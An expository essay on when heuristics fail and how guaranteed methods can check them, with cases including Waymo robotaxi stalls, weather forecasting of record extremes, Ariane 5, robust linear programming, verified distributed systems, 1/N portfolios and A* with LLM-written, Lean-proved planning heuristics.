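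Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars waited because staff replies were delayed. The driving software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requests confirmation from staff before a car crosses, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late.

This procedure works only if few cars need help at the same time. Suppose there are 1,000 cars and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average ten cars need help, and the number rarely exceeds 20. Waymo told city officials that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its global fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. That would be plenty for these 1,000 cars. But if a blackout raises the share needing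 help to 10%, 100 cars need it at once and 30 have to wait. The percentages are invented, but they show how one event can overwhelm a team that is large enough for unrelated requests. Waiting cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis did, and that remote assistance may struggle to untangle them if it treats each car separately.

The confirmation procedure was itself a heuristic. Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages, but nobody had proved it would work in a large one. However, people designed this heuristic, and the software's rule for dark signals seems to have been correct. The simplest explanation for many of the delays is that there weren't enough staff, and even a flawless driver would have stopped if it had to wait for permission.

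The learned driver may still have been at fault. Judging this requires knowing how often the staff rejected a car's plan. If they almost always approved it, the checks were unnecessary and Waymo can safely drop most of them. If they often rejected it, the software was less competent than it appears from the 7,000 crossings, and fewer checks would mean more dangerous crossings.

The mobile network may also have contributed to the stops. CBS News reports that it failed during the blackout and that cars lost contact with their base. Waymo does not mention either in its account. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators required them to have one. If lost connections caused some of the stops, extra staff would not have prevented all of them.

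The number of stalled cars is uncertain. The SFCTA says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, while ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The count of stops is more plausible, because one car can stop several times and Waymo had only a little over 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). There was about one long stop for every 4.4 dark signals crossed, but this isn't a failure rate, because some cars may have been stuck in ordinary traffic and others may have stopped for two minutes and then crossed successfully.

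Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would hesitate less at dark signals, and by revising the confirmation procedure. This is like telling the driver in the four-junction town about the closed street. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could both put out traffic lights and block streets, so better handling of dark signals would solve only part of the problem.

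Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, and the mayor then asked for statewide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). Holiday crowds are a different disturbance from a power cut, so the July incident is weak evidence about whether the December repair worked.

### Closed freeway lanes

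Waymo's problems with roadworks fit the heuristic explanation better, because the cars drove on instead of waiting for help. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes several cases in April and May 2026 when the software failed to recognise closed ramps or construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*.

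On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV said these incidents happened even though Waymo had made corrections after similar ones in May.

A closed lane is a small change to a freeway, and a car doesn't necessarily need a new map to detect it. A passenger whose car drove through a construction zone in May told CBS News that there were signs and lights and that the car sped up. The car may have relied on a shortcut, such as mainly following lane markings, which would work on most of a freeway but could lead it into a closed lane. Alternatively, the cameras may have missed the signs, or the software may have recognised the closure and then planned a bad route round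 it. In their statements, Waymo and the DMV don't identify which component failed.

The three cars on Route 101 also should not be counted as three independent failures. If they were running the same software, whatever misled the first car probably misled the others too. A closure that might confuse one human driver in a hundred could confuse every car in a fleet.

Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). But Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions, so they would not have affected this rate. As with test accuracy, an average over all miles driven can improve while performance in a rare situation stays poor. To measure that performance, one would need to know how many construction zones the cars handled correctly and how often human drivers make the same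 mistake.

Evidence from incidents is nearly always incomplete. If a system copes with 99 changes and fails on one, only the failure is likely to make the news. Waymo published its figure of 7,000 successful crossings only after its stalled cars had caused a scandal. Companies also decide much of what outsiders learn. When regulators questioned Waymo in January 2026, its lawyer called the number of stalled cars a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). Nobody can rerun the San Francisco blackout without the robotaxis to find out how much of the gridlock they caused.

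### Sepsis alerts and flu searches

Epic, which sells medical records software, supplied hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.50. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level used in the study, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

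Moving to a new hospital changes many things at once, including the patients, the staff and the way they keep records. Epic had also defined sepsis by billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria, so part of the drop in performance may come from scoring the model's predictions against a different definition.

The model may also have relied on a shortcut. One of its inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, which is a good sign of sepsis in old records but little use as an early warning. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found that the model did little or no better than chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Epic had by then released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. That may help with differences between hospitals, but local data can contain the same shortcut.

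Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor about flu-like illness. Google had fitted it to past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which are published with a delay. In 2014, Lazer and colleagues reported that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Projecting forward from the CDC's older figures gave more accurate estimates.

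The errors in Google Flu Trends are a good example of how a heuristic can fail when conditions change. The model estimated flu levels using a link between searches and illness that had held in earlier years, but people can search for flu more often without more of them being ill. Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's own changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related search terms, had weakened the link. They found that adding recent CDC figures to the model made it considerably more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

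### Record-breaking weather

Weather researchers can test a learned model and a physics-based model on the same unusual conditions. The physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves equations for how it will change. The learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict what comes next. Neither guarantees a correct forecast, since even the physics-based model approximates processes smaller than a grid cell. But the laws of physics still hold in record-breaking weather, while a neural network may forecast poorly when conditions fall outside the range of its training data.

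*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It counts a record whenever the temperature or wind at one place went beyond every value for that calendar month between 1979 and 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records in 2020, although a single heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring places.

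The learned models were usually more accurate than HRES across all land forecasts, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at nearly every forecast length. The learned models underestimated temperatures in record heat, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin over the old record. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' forecasts have a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in their training data.

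Part of this result may come from the scoring method. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature has a 10% chance of being 40°C, which would break the record of 38°C, and will otherwise be 30°C. A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 31°C. Whenever the temperature reaches 40°C, the network is wrong by 9 degrees, even if its estimate of the probabilities is perfect. A forecaster who predicts 40°C every day makes no error on those days, but the forecast is useless. Scoring only the days with extreme weather therefore rewards false alarms, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew about this and also used measures that count false alarms, and HRES still did better on those.

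The learned models did better on some measures in Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a later study that shares an author with the first. It used weather from 2022 and a newer learned model, Aurora, alongside two of the earlier ones. Its error rates work out as follows for every 1,000 heat records that occurred:

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
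|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 1,521 | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 599 | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Pangu-Weather | 366 | 184 | 816 | 182 |
| Aurora | 380 | 268 | 732 | 112 |

HRES caught about twice as many heat records as Aurora but gave nearly nine times as many false alarms. If a missed record does $c$ times as much harm as a false alarm, HRES is the better choice when

$$469c + 990 < 732c + 112,$$

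which means when $c$ is more than about 3.3. For heatwave warnings it may well be.

The ranking also changed with the scoring method. HRES generally did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred, but it did worst at longer forecast lengths on a score that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. When they corrected each model's systematic biases before scoring, neither side was consistently ahead.

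But forecasting an average doesn't explain the whole difference. In the example with 30°C and 40°C, a forecaster could choose between the two temperatures at random, with the right probabilities. On days that reach 40°C, its forecasts would still average 31°C, and its mean squared error would be 90, compared with 81 for a forecaster who always says 31°C. So predicting one possible outcome instead of an average doesn't by itself give HRES an advantage on record days. For heat, HRES may have done better partly because it predicted records too often. But it predicted close to the right number of cold and wind records and still missed fewer than any of the learned models, so some of its advantage there may be real.

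An ensemble is a set of forecasts that together express how likely different outcomes are. Using one avoids the problem of comparing an average with a single outcome. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%, but made it predict too many records.

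These results depend on which data are used as the record of the actual weather. One standard dataset contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and another contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned ensembles clearly did better on the second dataset, but results on the first were mixed. They also did better when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. The physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63% of station records entirely, compared with 50% to 52% for the learned ones.

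For heat, the evidence no longer supports the general claim that physics-based models are better at forecasting records. Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and they don't rule out that learned models have trouble going beyond their training data. A local record may not be a good test of this, because 40°C was a record in London but is common in hotter places, and the training data for a global model include many such days. Some of the newer models were also trained on years after 2017.

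A more direct test changes a model's training data but keeps the weather it forecasts the same. Zhang and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which a learned model called FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them.

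## When guaranteed methods fail and simple heuristics hold up

Learned systems tend to fail when conditions fall outside the range of their training examples. A method with a proven guarantee can fail in much the same way when the proof's assumptions no longer hold. Its answer can also be provably the best for the data it received but useless if the data changes slightly. A cruder method sometimes does better in these cases, which is the best argument against always preferring a guarantee.

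### Preconditions that stop holding

Suppose a map has three one-way streets: A to B (length 2), A to C (3) and C to B (−2). Distances can't be negative, but the lengths could stand for the energy an electric car uses, which is negative when the car recharges its battery going downhill. Dijkstra's algorithm settles B before C, at length 2, and never reconsiders a settled junction, so it misses the route through C, whose length is 3 − 2 = 1.

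The proof fails here because the last part of the rival route, from C to B, has length −2.

Adding 2 to every street so that no length is negative doesn't solve the problem, because it adds more to routes with more streets. The direct route then has length 4 and the route through C has length 5, so the algorithm still picks the wrong one. The Bellman–Ford method, which keeps revising its distances, is guaranteed to find the shortest route even with negative lengths, as long as no loop of streets has a negative total. But it is slower, so a programmer who knows that all the lengths are non-negative has good reason to use Dijkstra's algorithm.

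Anyone can check a list of lengths for negative numbers, but a precondition that nobody has written down is much harder to check.

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to guidance software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. The number always stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number soon became too large. The guidance computer detected the error and shut down, as its specification required.

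A fraction of a second earlier, a backup computer had shut down for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had tested this reasoning against a flight path, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance system's specification. Nothing in the code explained why the three variables were unprotected, so a reviewer could easily have missed the assumption.

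The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running for a while so that a launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

The backup computer also depended on the assumption that the two computers would fail independently. If each fails on one flight in a thousand, independent failures would stop both on one flight in a million. But these computers ran identical software on the same flight, so an input that stopped one would also stop the other. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, for which a backup works well.

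Nobody had formally proved that the conversion was safe, but the engineers' argument had the same form as a guarantee and seems to have been sound for Ariane 4. The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption about the values in the software, check the range of each variable, and include the flight path in specifications and tests. It also recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data. A rough estimate of the rocket's orientation, with no guarantee of accuracy, would have been more useful than a shutdown that followed the specification.

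### Optimal plans that small errors ruin

Even when every precondition holds, a provably optimal answer can be useless if its input figures are slightly wrong. The simplex method, for example, solves linear programs, which are planning problems in which each constraint sets a limit on a weighted sum of quantities. Its answer is guaranteed to be optimal only for the weights, or coefficients, it was given.

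Optimal plans often use all of a limited resource. If a bakery has 600 minutes of oven time and bakes loaves one at a time for 3 minutes each, it can make 200 loaves. If each loaf actually takes 3.03 minutes, 200 loaves need 606 minutes. The 1% error in baking time causes a 1% overrun, which the baker can probably tolerate.

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) showed that far worse overruns are possible. They took 90 problems from a standard collection called NETLIB, found the optimal plan for each, changed some coefficients at random by no more than 0.01%, and checked whether the plan still satisfied the constraints. They changed only figures such as −8.598819, which look like measurements or forecasts, and left simple fractions alone.

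In 13 of the 90 problems, the plan violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its limit. The violation was over 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in a problem called PILOT4 (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009).

They also print one of PILOT4's constraints in full, which shows how such a small error can do so much damage. The constraint requires a certain sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal plan, one term contributes about 104,958 and seven others together subtract about 104,935, which leaves exactly the required amount. Because this amount is a small difference between two large numbers, a small error in either can swamp it. If the coefficients of the seven terms are really 0.1% larger, they subtract another 105, and the plan misses the requirement by about 450%. With random errors of up to 0.1%, which don't all point the same way, the plan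 still violates this constraint half the time, and by more than 150% in 18% of cases.

A driver who learns that a street is closed can rerun Dijkstra's algorithm on the corrected map. The users of PILOT4 can't correct its coefficients and solve it again, because they don't know the true values.

Robust optimisation deals with this by looking for a single plan that works for a whole range of figures. The planner first chooses an uncertainty set $U$, which contains every combination of figures that the plan should withstand. If $x$ is the plan, $c$ the costs, $A$ the coefficients and $b$ the limits, the problem becomes

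$$\min_{x,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad c^{T}x \le t,\;\; Ax \le b \quad\text{for every } (c,A,b)\in U,$$

where $t$ is the highest cost that the plan could have for any figures in $U$.

This looks like an infinite list of constraints, but it often reduces to a short one. If each coefficient $a_j$ in a constraint may be wrong by up to $\delta_j$, the worst case is

$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \sum_j \delta_j\,|x_j| \le b.$$

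The second sum is a safety margin. It is large for any plan that relies on huge quantities cancelling out, so the solver avoids such plans. In the bakery, with a possible error of 0.03 minutes per loaf, the constraint becomes $3.03x \le 600$, and the robust plan is to bake 198 loaves.

If the errors are random and independent, they are unlikely to all take their worst values at once. The planner can then use the smaller margin

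$$\Omega\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j s_j^2 x_j^2},$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the error in $a_j$ and $\Omega$ sets the level of safety. For normally distributed errors, setting $\Omega$ to 5.24 keeps the risk of violating the constraint to about one in a million or less.

For the NETLIB problems, protection was cheap. Guarding against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective, such as the total cost, by less than 1% in every problem. It cost more in an antenna design described by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*. The antenna has 40 rings, each with an adjustable weight, and should respond to signals from nearly overhead while ignoring those from lower in the sky. The wanted response is between 0.9 and 1. The strongest unwanted response, over 100 random sets of errors in the weights, was:

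| Design | Exact weights | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for exact weights | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust to random errors | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
| Robust to worst-case errors | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

With exact weights, the robust designs pick up 3.5 to 6 times as much unwanted signal as the optimal one. But nobody can set the weights exactly, and an error of one part in a thousand makes the optimal antenna useless. For such a small error to matter this much, some of its weights must be in the thousands, so the optimal design depends on cancellation, as PILOT4 does.

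A third example is a frame of thin bars that has to support a load, where protection sacrificed almost no performance. A stray force only 1% as strong as the intended load could make the optimal frame deform 17 times as much as it did under the full load. The robust frame deformed just 0.2% more than the optimal one under the intended load, and its deformation hardly increased under the worst load in its uncertainty set. How much performance protection sacrifices thus depends on whether the problem has another solution that is nearly as good and doesn't rely on exact figures.

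Even a robust plan's guarantee holds only if the true figures lie in $U$. Someone has to choose $U$, and a set based on Ariane 4 flights would have given no protection on Ariane 5. Robust problems can also be too hard to solve exactly. The robust version of a linear program is usually manageable, but some problems with quadratic constraints become NP-hard with even a simple uncertainty set, and the planner has to settle for an approximation.

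These studies are good evidence against trusting an optimal plan without testing it, but they don't show that heuristics are better. None of them compares an optimal plan with an experienced planner's rule-of-thumb plan. A baker who habitually leaves some slack may well cope with a small error, but wouldn't know how large an error the slack could absorb. In 77 of the 90 NETLIB problems, errors of 0.01% caused no violation above 50%.

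### Proofs that leave out part of the system

In formal verification, programmers write a mathematical proof that their program meets its specification, and a computer checks every step. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems built this way. Each keeps data consistent across several machines, even if a machine crashes or a message arrives late.

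Of the 16 bugs the researchers found, 11 were in the shim layer (the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk), 3 were in the verification tools and 2 were in the specifications. They found none in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although they specifically looked for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the search.

Most of the shim-layer bugs made the precondition P false. Verdi was written as if each client request would arrive in one piece, and it crashed when a request arrived in several. It also erased the old copy of its data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between destroyed both. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one.

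One of the 11 shim-layer bugs was a crash in code generated from the verified program itself. The proof had not covered memory use, and a function that listed missing requests ran out of memory if one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others.

The two specification bugs concerned Q, the property to be proved. IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. A bank using the altered program could have made the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and had not meant to prove exactly-once behaviour. The other bug was in an example program for Chapar, where a check could never fail because it repeated a condition the program had just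 tested.

Two of the three bugs in the verification tools could let an incorrect program pass, so a successful verification did not always mean that a valid proof existed.

Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed known bugs in mature, unverified distributed systems and found many protocol bugs. The verified systems had none, which suggests that the proofs worked where they applied. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no shim-layer bugs. The sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes. But the results favour extending the proofs and testing the code around them, and they give no reason to replace verified code with unverified code.

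A proof about a design covers even less than a proof about a program. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a blog post by Antithesis, which sells software testing, argues that programs based on a verified protocol are only as reliable as their programmers' assumptions.

### Equal shares and poor estimates

Robust optimisation requires some idea of how wrong the figures might be. Investors often have only a few years of past returns to go on, and in that situation a very simple heuristic has done surprisingly well.

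The standard theory of investment, mean-variance optimisation, balances expected return against risk. It chooses the share of money $w$ in each asset to maximise

$$w^{T}\mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,w^{T}\Sigma\,w,$$

where $\mu$ contains the expected returns, $\Sigma$ describes how much the returns vary and how far they move together, and $\gamma$ measures the investor's dislike of risk. With the correct inputs, no other portfolio scores higher. But for 50 funds the inputs are 50 expected returns and 1,275 variances and covariances, and the investor has to estimate them all. The equal-share rule, usually called 1/N, puts the same amount in each of $N$ funds and needs no estimates.

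DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared investing equal shares in each asset with 14 versions of mean-variance optimisation, including some designed to reduce the effect of estimation error. They used seven sets of data and tested each method on returns not used in its estimates. None of the 14 consistently beat equal shares on return relative to risk, on the risk-free return that an investor would find equally attractive, or on the amount of trading. They concluded that errors in the estimates outweighed the benefits of optimising.

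An example with two funds makes the reason clear. Suppose that each fund's yearly return has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20%, that the correlation $\rho$ between them is 0.9, and that $\gamma$ is 5. If the investor estimates that the first fund will earn $\hat\Delta$ more per year than the second, the optimal share in the first is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\hat\Delta}{2\gamma\sigma^2(1-\rho)} = \frac12 + 25\,\hat\Delta.$$

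An estimated advantage of two percentage points is therefore enough to move all the money into the first fund. With ten years of data, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Even if the funds are equally good, a typical error leads the investor to put about 120% of the money into one fund, raising the extra 20% by short-selling the other. More frequent data doesn't help much, because the precision of an estimated average return depends mainly on the number of years covered.

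Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) explain the success of simple rules like this one by the trade-off between bias and variance. The expected squared error of an estimate is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where bias is the average error over many possible samples of data and variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. A rule that ignores the data has no variance, so it can predict better than an unbiased method if its bias is small enough.

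In the two-fund example, equal shares amount to assuming that the difference in expected return is zero. If the true difference is $\Delta$, the squared bias is $\Delta^2$. The unbiased estimate has a variance of $0.008/T$ after $T$ years, so optimising becomes the better choice when

$$T > \frac{0.008}{\Delta^2}.$$

That takes 20 years if the true difference is two percentage points, 80 years if it is one point, and 320 years if it is half a point.

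The investor can also compromise by multiplying the estimated difference by a number between 0 and 1 before optimising. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and here it pulls the portfolio towards equal shares. For a true difference of two points, the average loss compared with an investor who knows the true figures, in percentage points of risk-adjusted return a year, would be:

| Years of data | Equal shares | Full optimisation | Best shrinkage |
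|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Shrinkage always does best in this table only because the calculation uses the best possible amount of shrinkage, which depends on the true difference. A real investor would have to estimate that amount too. The example also assumes that the investor knows the risks exactly and that the risks never change. A century of data is not much use if the market has changed greatly over that time.

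The time optimising takes to pay off is not fixed. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes Gigerenzer's claim that optimising across fifty funds would take about five hundred years to pay off, but warns that the academic evidence is messier than this suggests.

Other researchers have disputed the result. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) argued that the original comparison focused on portfolios with unusually high estimation risk, and they proposed optimised strategies that did better than equal shares (1/N). Bowei Li identified 13 mean-variance rules that their proponents claim beat 1/N, and pointed out that tests on a few datasets can suffer from selection bias. This concern applies to the original result, which used seven datasets, as well as to the replies.

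Combining the two approaches looks promising. In *Optimal Portfolio Diversification*, Brandouy, Mathieu and Veryzhenko (2012) simulated a market in which groups of artificial investors competed. The best strategy in the long run always combined mean-variance optimisation with equal shares.

An article in Benefits Canada, a trade magazine, criticizes 1/N for ignoring essential investment knowledge. The criticism is fair because an investor may know some things without relying on a short record of returns, such as that shares are riskier than cash. The rule's results also depend on the list of funds, so whoever chooses the list can produce almost any mixture. With nine share funds and one cash fund, the rule puts 90% of the money into shares, and with one share fund and nine cash funds, it puts in 10%.

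The rule does guarantee a limit on the loss from any one bankruptcy. If an investor has just divided the money equally among 25 companies and one goes bankrupt, the loss from that bankruptcy can't exceed 4% of the portfolio. An optimised portfolio has no such limit unless the investor adds one as a constraint.

### Correct answers and robust answers

A correct algorithm gives an answer with the required property $Q$ for every input that meets its precondition, but it can give a different answer for each input. An answer $y$ is robust if that one answer keeps the property when the input changes within some range $U$:

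$$\text{for every } x' \in U:\quad Q(x', y).$$

A correct algorithm is neither sufficient nor necessary for a robust answer. The antenna and PILOT4 solutions came from correct algorithms but were not robust. An equal-share portfolio is rarely the best one for any particular set of expected returns, but errors in the data can't change it.

A correct algorithm is enough if someone can run it again whenever the input changes, but robustness matters when that is impossible or comes too late. Suppose the driver in the four-junction town wants to go from A to D, and has to drive to B to find out whether the street from B to D is open. The route A–B–D has length 2 if the street is open. If it is closed, the driver has to continue from B through C, for a total of 4. The route A–C–D has length 3 either way.

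If street B–D is closed on one day in a hundred, going by B averages 2.02 and is clearly better for most drivers. If it is closed every other day, both routes average 3. A driver whose trip must never be longer than 3 should go by C in both cases, even though the route through B is shorter whenever the street is open. Dijkstra's algorithm can't compare these options if its input is a single map on which every street is either open or closed. But adding up the two streets on the route through C proves that it never exceeds 3, whether or not B–D is open, so this driver can have both a guarantee and a robust route.

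## Checking or limiting a heuristic with a guaranteed procedure

People can also use a heuristic and limit the harm from its errors with a guaranteed procedure. For example, a guess can direct a search that would find the right answer anyway, or a checker can reject bad guesses. Each design prevents some failures but not others, and each takes extra time or money or reduces performance.

### Guided search

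Dijkstra's algorithm explores in all directions, including away from the destination. A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, also uses an estimate $h$ of the distance still to go from each junction. It picks the frontier junction with the smallest

$$g + h,$$

where $g$ is the shortest distance found so far from the start.

The estimate $h$ can come from a rule of thumb, a neural network or anything else. If it never exceeds the true remaining distance, it is called admissible, and A* always returns a shortest route. Suppose the shortest route has length $L$ and A* is about to accept a longer one. Some junction on the shortest route must still be on the frontier with its correct distance from the start, $g$. Its $h$ is no more than the length of the rest of that route, so its $g+h$ is at most $L$, and A*, which picks the lowest $g+h$, would have picked that junction first.

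In the four-junction town, the distances to D are 2 from A, 1 from B and 1 from C. Suppose a driver saves these as estimates and street B–D then closes. The true distances from A and B rise to 3, so the old estimates for them are too low, which is safe for A*. On the new map, A* tries B first, finds no useful route there, and returns the correct route, A–C–D.

Now suppose the driver saved the estimates during the closure (3 from A, 3 from B and 1 from C) and B–D reopens. A* ranks C at 2 + 1 = 3 and B at 1 + 3 = 4, so it goes through C, reaches D at distance 3 and stops, although A–B–D has length 2. A safe estimate can become unsafe when a road opens, but not when one closes, because closing a road never shortens the remaining distances.

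By the same argument as before, if no estimate is more than $\delta$ too high, the route is at most $\delta$ longer than the shortest. Here the estimate for B was 2 too high, and the route was 1 longer than the shortest.

There is also an easy test for a new road. An estimate is admissible if it is zero at the destination and satisfies

$$h(u) \le \text{length}(u,v) + h(v)$$

for every street from $u$ to $v$, because adding up these conditions along any route shows that the route is at least as long as the estimate at its start. Closing a street removes a condition, and opening one adds a condition for each direction of travel. If the estimates passed before, the driver only has to check the new street. B–D fails, because 3 is more than 1 + 0.

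Straight-line distance still passes this test when a new road is built, since no road is shorter than the straight line between its ends. An estimate of travel time can fail it, because a new motorway may be faster than the estimate assumed.

A* does not guarantee a fast search. If its estimates are all zero, it does the same work as Dijkstra's algorithm. It also needs the current map, though its estimates can be out of date.

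### Estimates written by language models

The same method works for planning problems, with states in place of junctions and actions in place of streets. Planning researchers call any such estimate a heuristic, even when someone has proved it admissible. Experts used to write the best heuristics by hand, but language models can now write them.

Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that compute estimates in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*. The best program solved 368 of 720 unseen tasks, compared with 352 for the strongest handwritten one. They used a greedy search, which ignores $g$ and always goes to the state with the lowest estimate. Every plan it returns is valid, and with enough time and memory it finds a plan if one exists, provided that the estimate never marks a solvable state as hopeless. But the plan's length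 has no guaranteed limit, because nobody has proved the estimates admissible.

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) required a proof as well. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an estimate for each of 13 planning domains and a proof that each estimate is admissible. The proofs are in Lean, a programming language with a small built-in program, called the kernel, that checks every step.

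One of the domains is about a lift that takes passengers to their floors. If $W$ passengers are waiting, $R$ are aboard, and the lift still has to visit $F$ floors other than the one it is on, the estimate is

$$2W + R + F.$$

Each waiting passenger must board and leave, each passenger aboard must leave, and the lift must make at least one move for every floor. Therefore, no plan can be shorter than the estimate, for any number of passengers and floors. Testing on sample problems could not have proved this.

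Within 300 seconds per task, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 348 of 1,170 test tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading planner. More than half of this lead came from one domain, where LeanPlan solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. Scorpion did better in five of the other twelve domains. Writing an estimate and its proof took about 70 minutes and $17 in model fees per domain, and the result works for every later task in that domain. LeanPlan's machine-checked search took about 1.5 times as long as Scorpion's search when neither had a useful estimate.

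Each proof assumes certain facts about the tasks, for example that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these facts before searching and rejects a task that violates them. It rejected three test tasks, one of which Scorpion solved. The checks also exposed a mistake in a competition file, which put a robot on a tile and listed that tile as empty. Pereira and colleagues point out that the proofs do not cover the Lean kernel, the Lean compiler, the program that reads the planning files, or the definitions of what those files mean.

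A method by Phung and colleagues doesn't need a separate proof for each domain. The language model only chooses which details of a task to ignore, and a standard procedure solves the simplified task to get the estimate. Ignoring details can't make the task harder, so a bad choice may slow the search but can't make the estimate too high.

### Proposing and checking

A checker is a simple, trusted procedure that accepts a proposed answer only if it meets the specification. It can check that a route is legal by going through the streets one by one. Checking that no other route is shorter requires a certificate, extra information that lets the checker prove the answer right without repeating the search.

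The saved distances 2, 1, 1 and 0 are a certificate that the route A–B–D is optimal. On each of the five streets, the numbers at the two ends differ by no more than the street's length, so no route from A to D can be shorter than 2, which is the length of A–B–D. This proof holds whether the numbers came from Dijkstra's algorithm, a language model or a guess.

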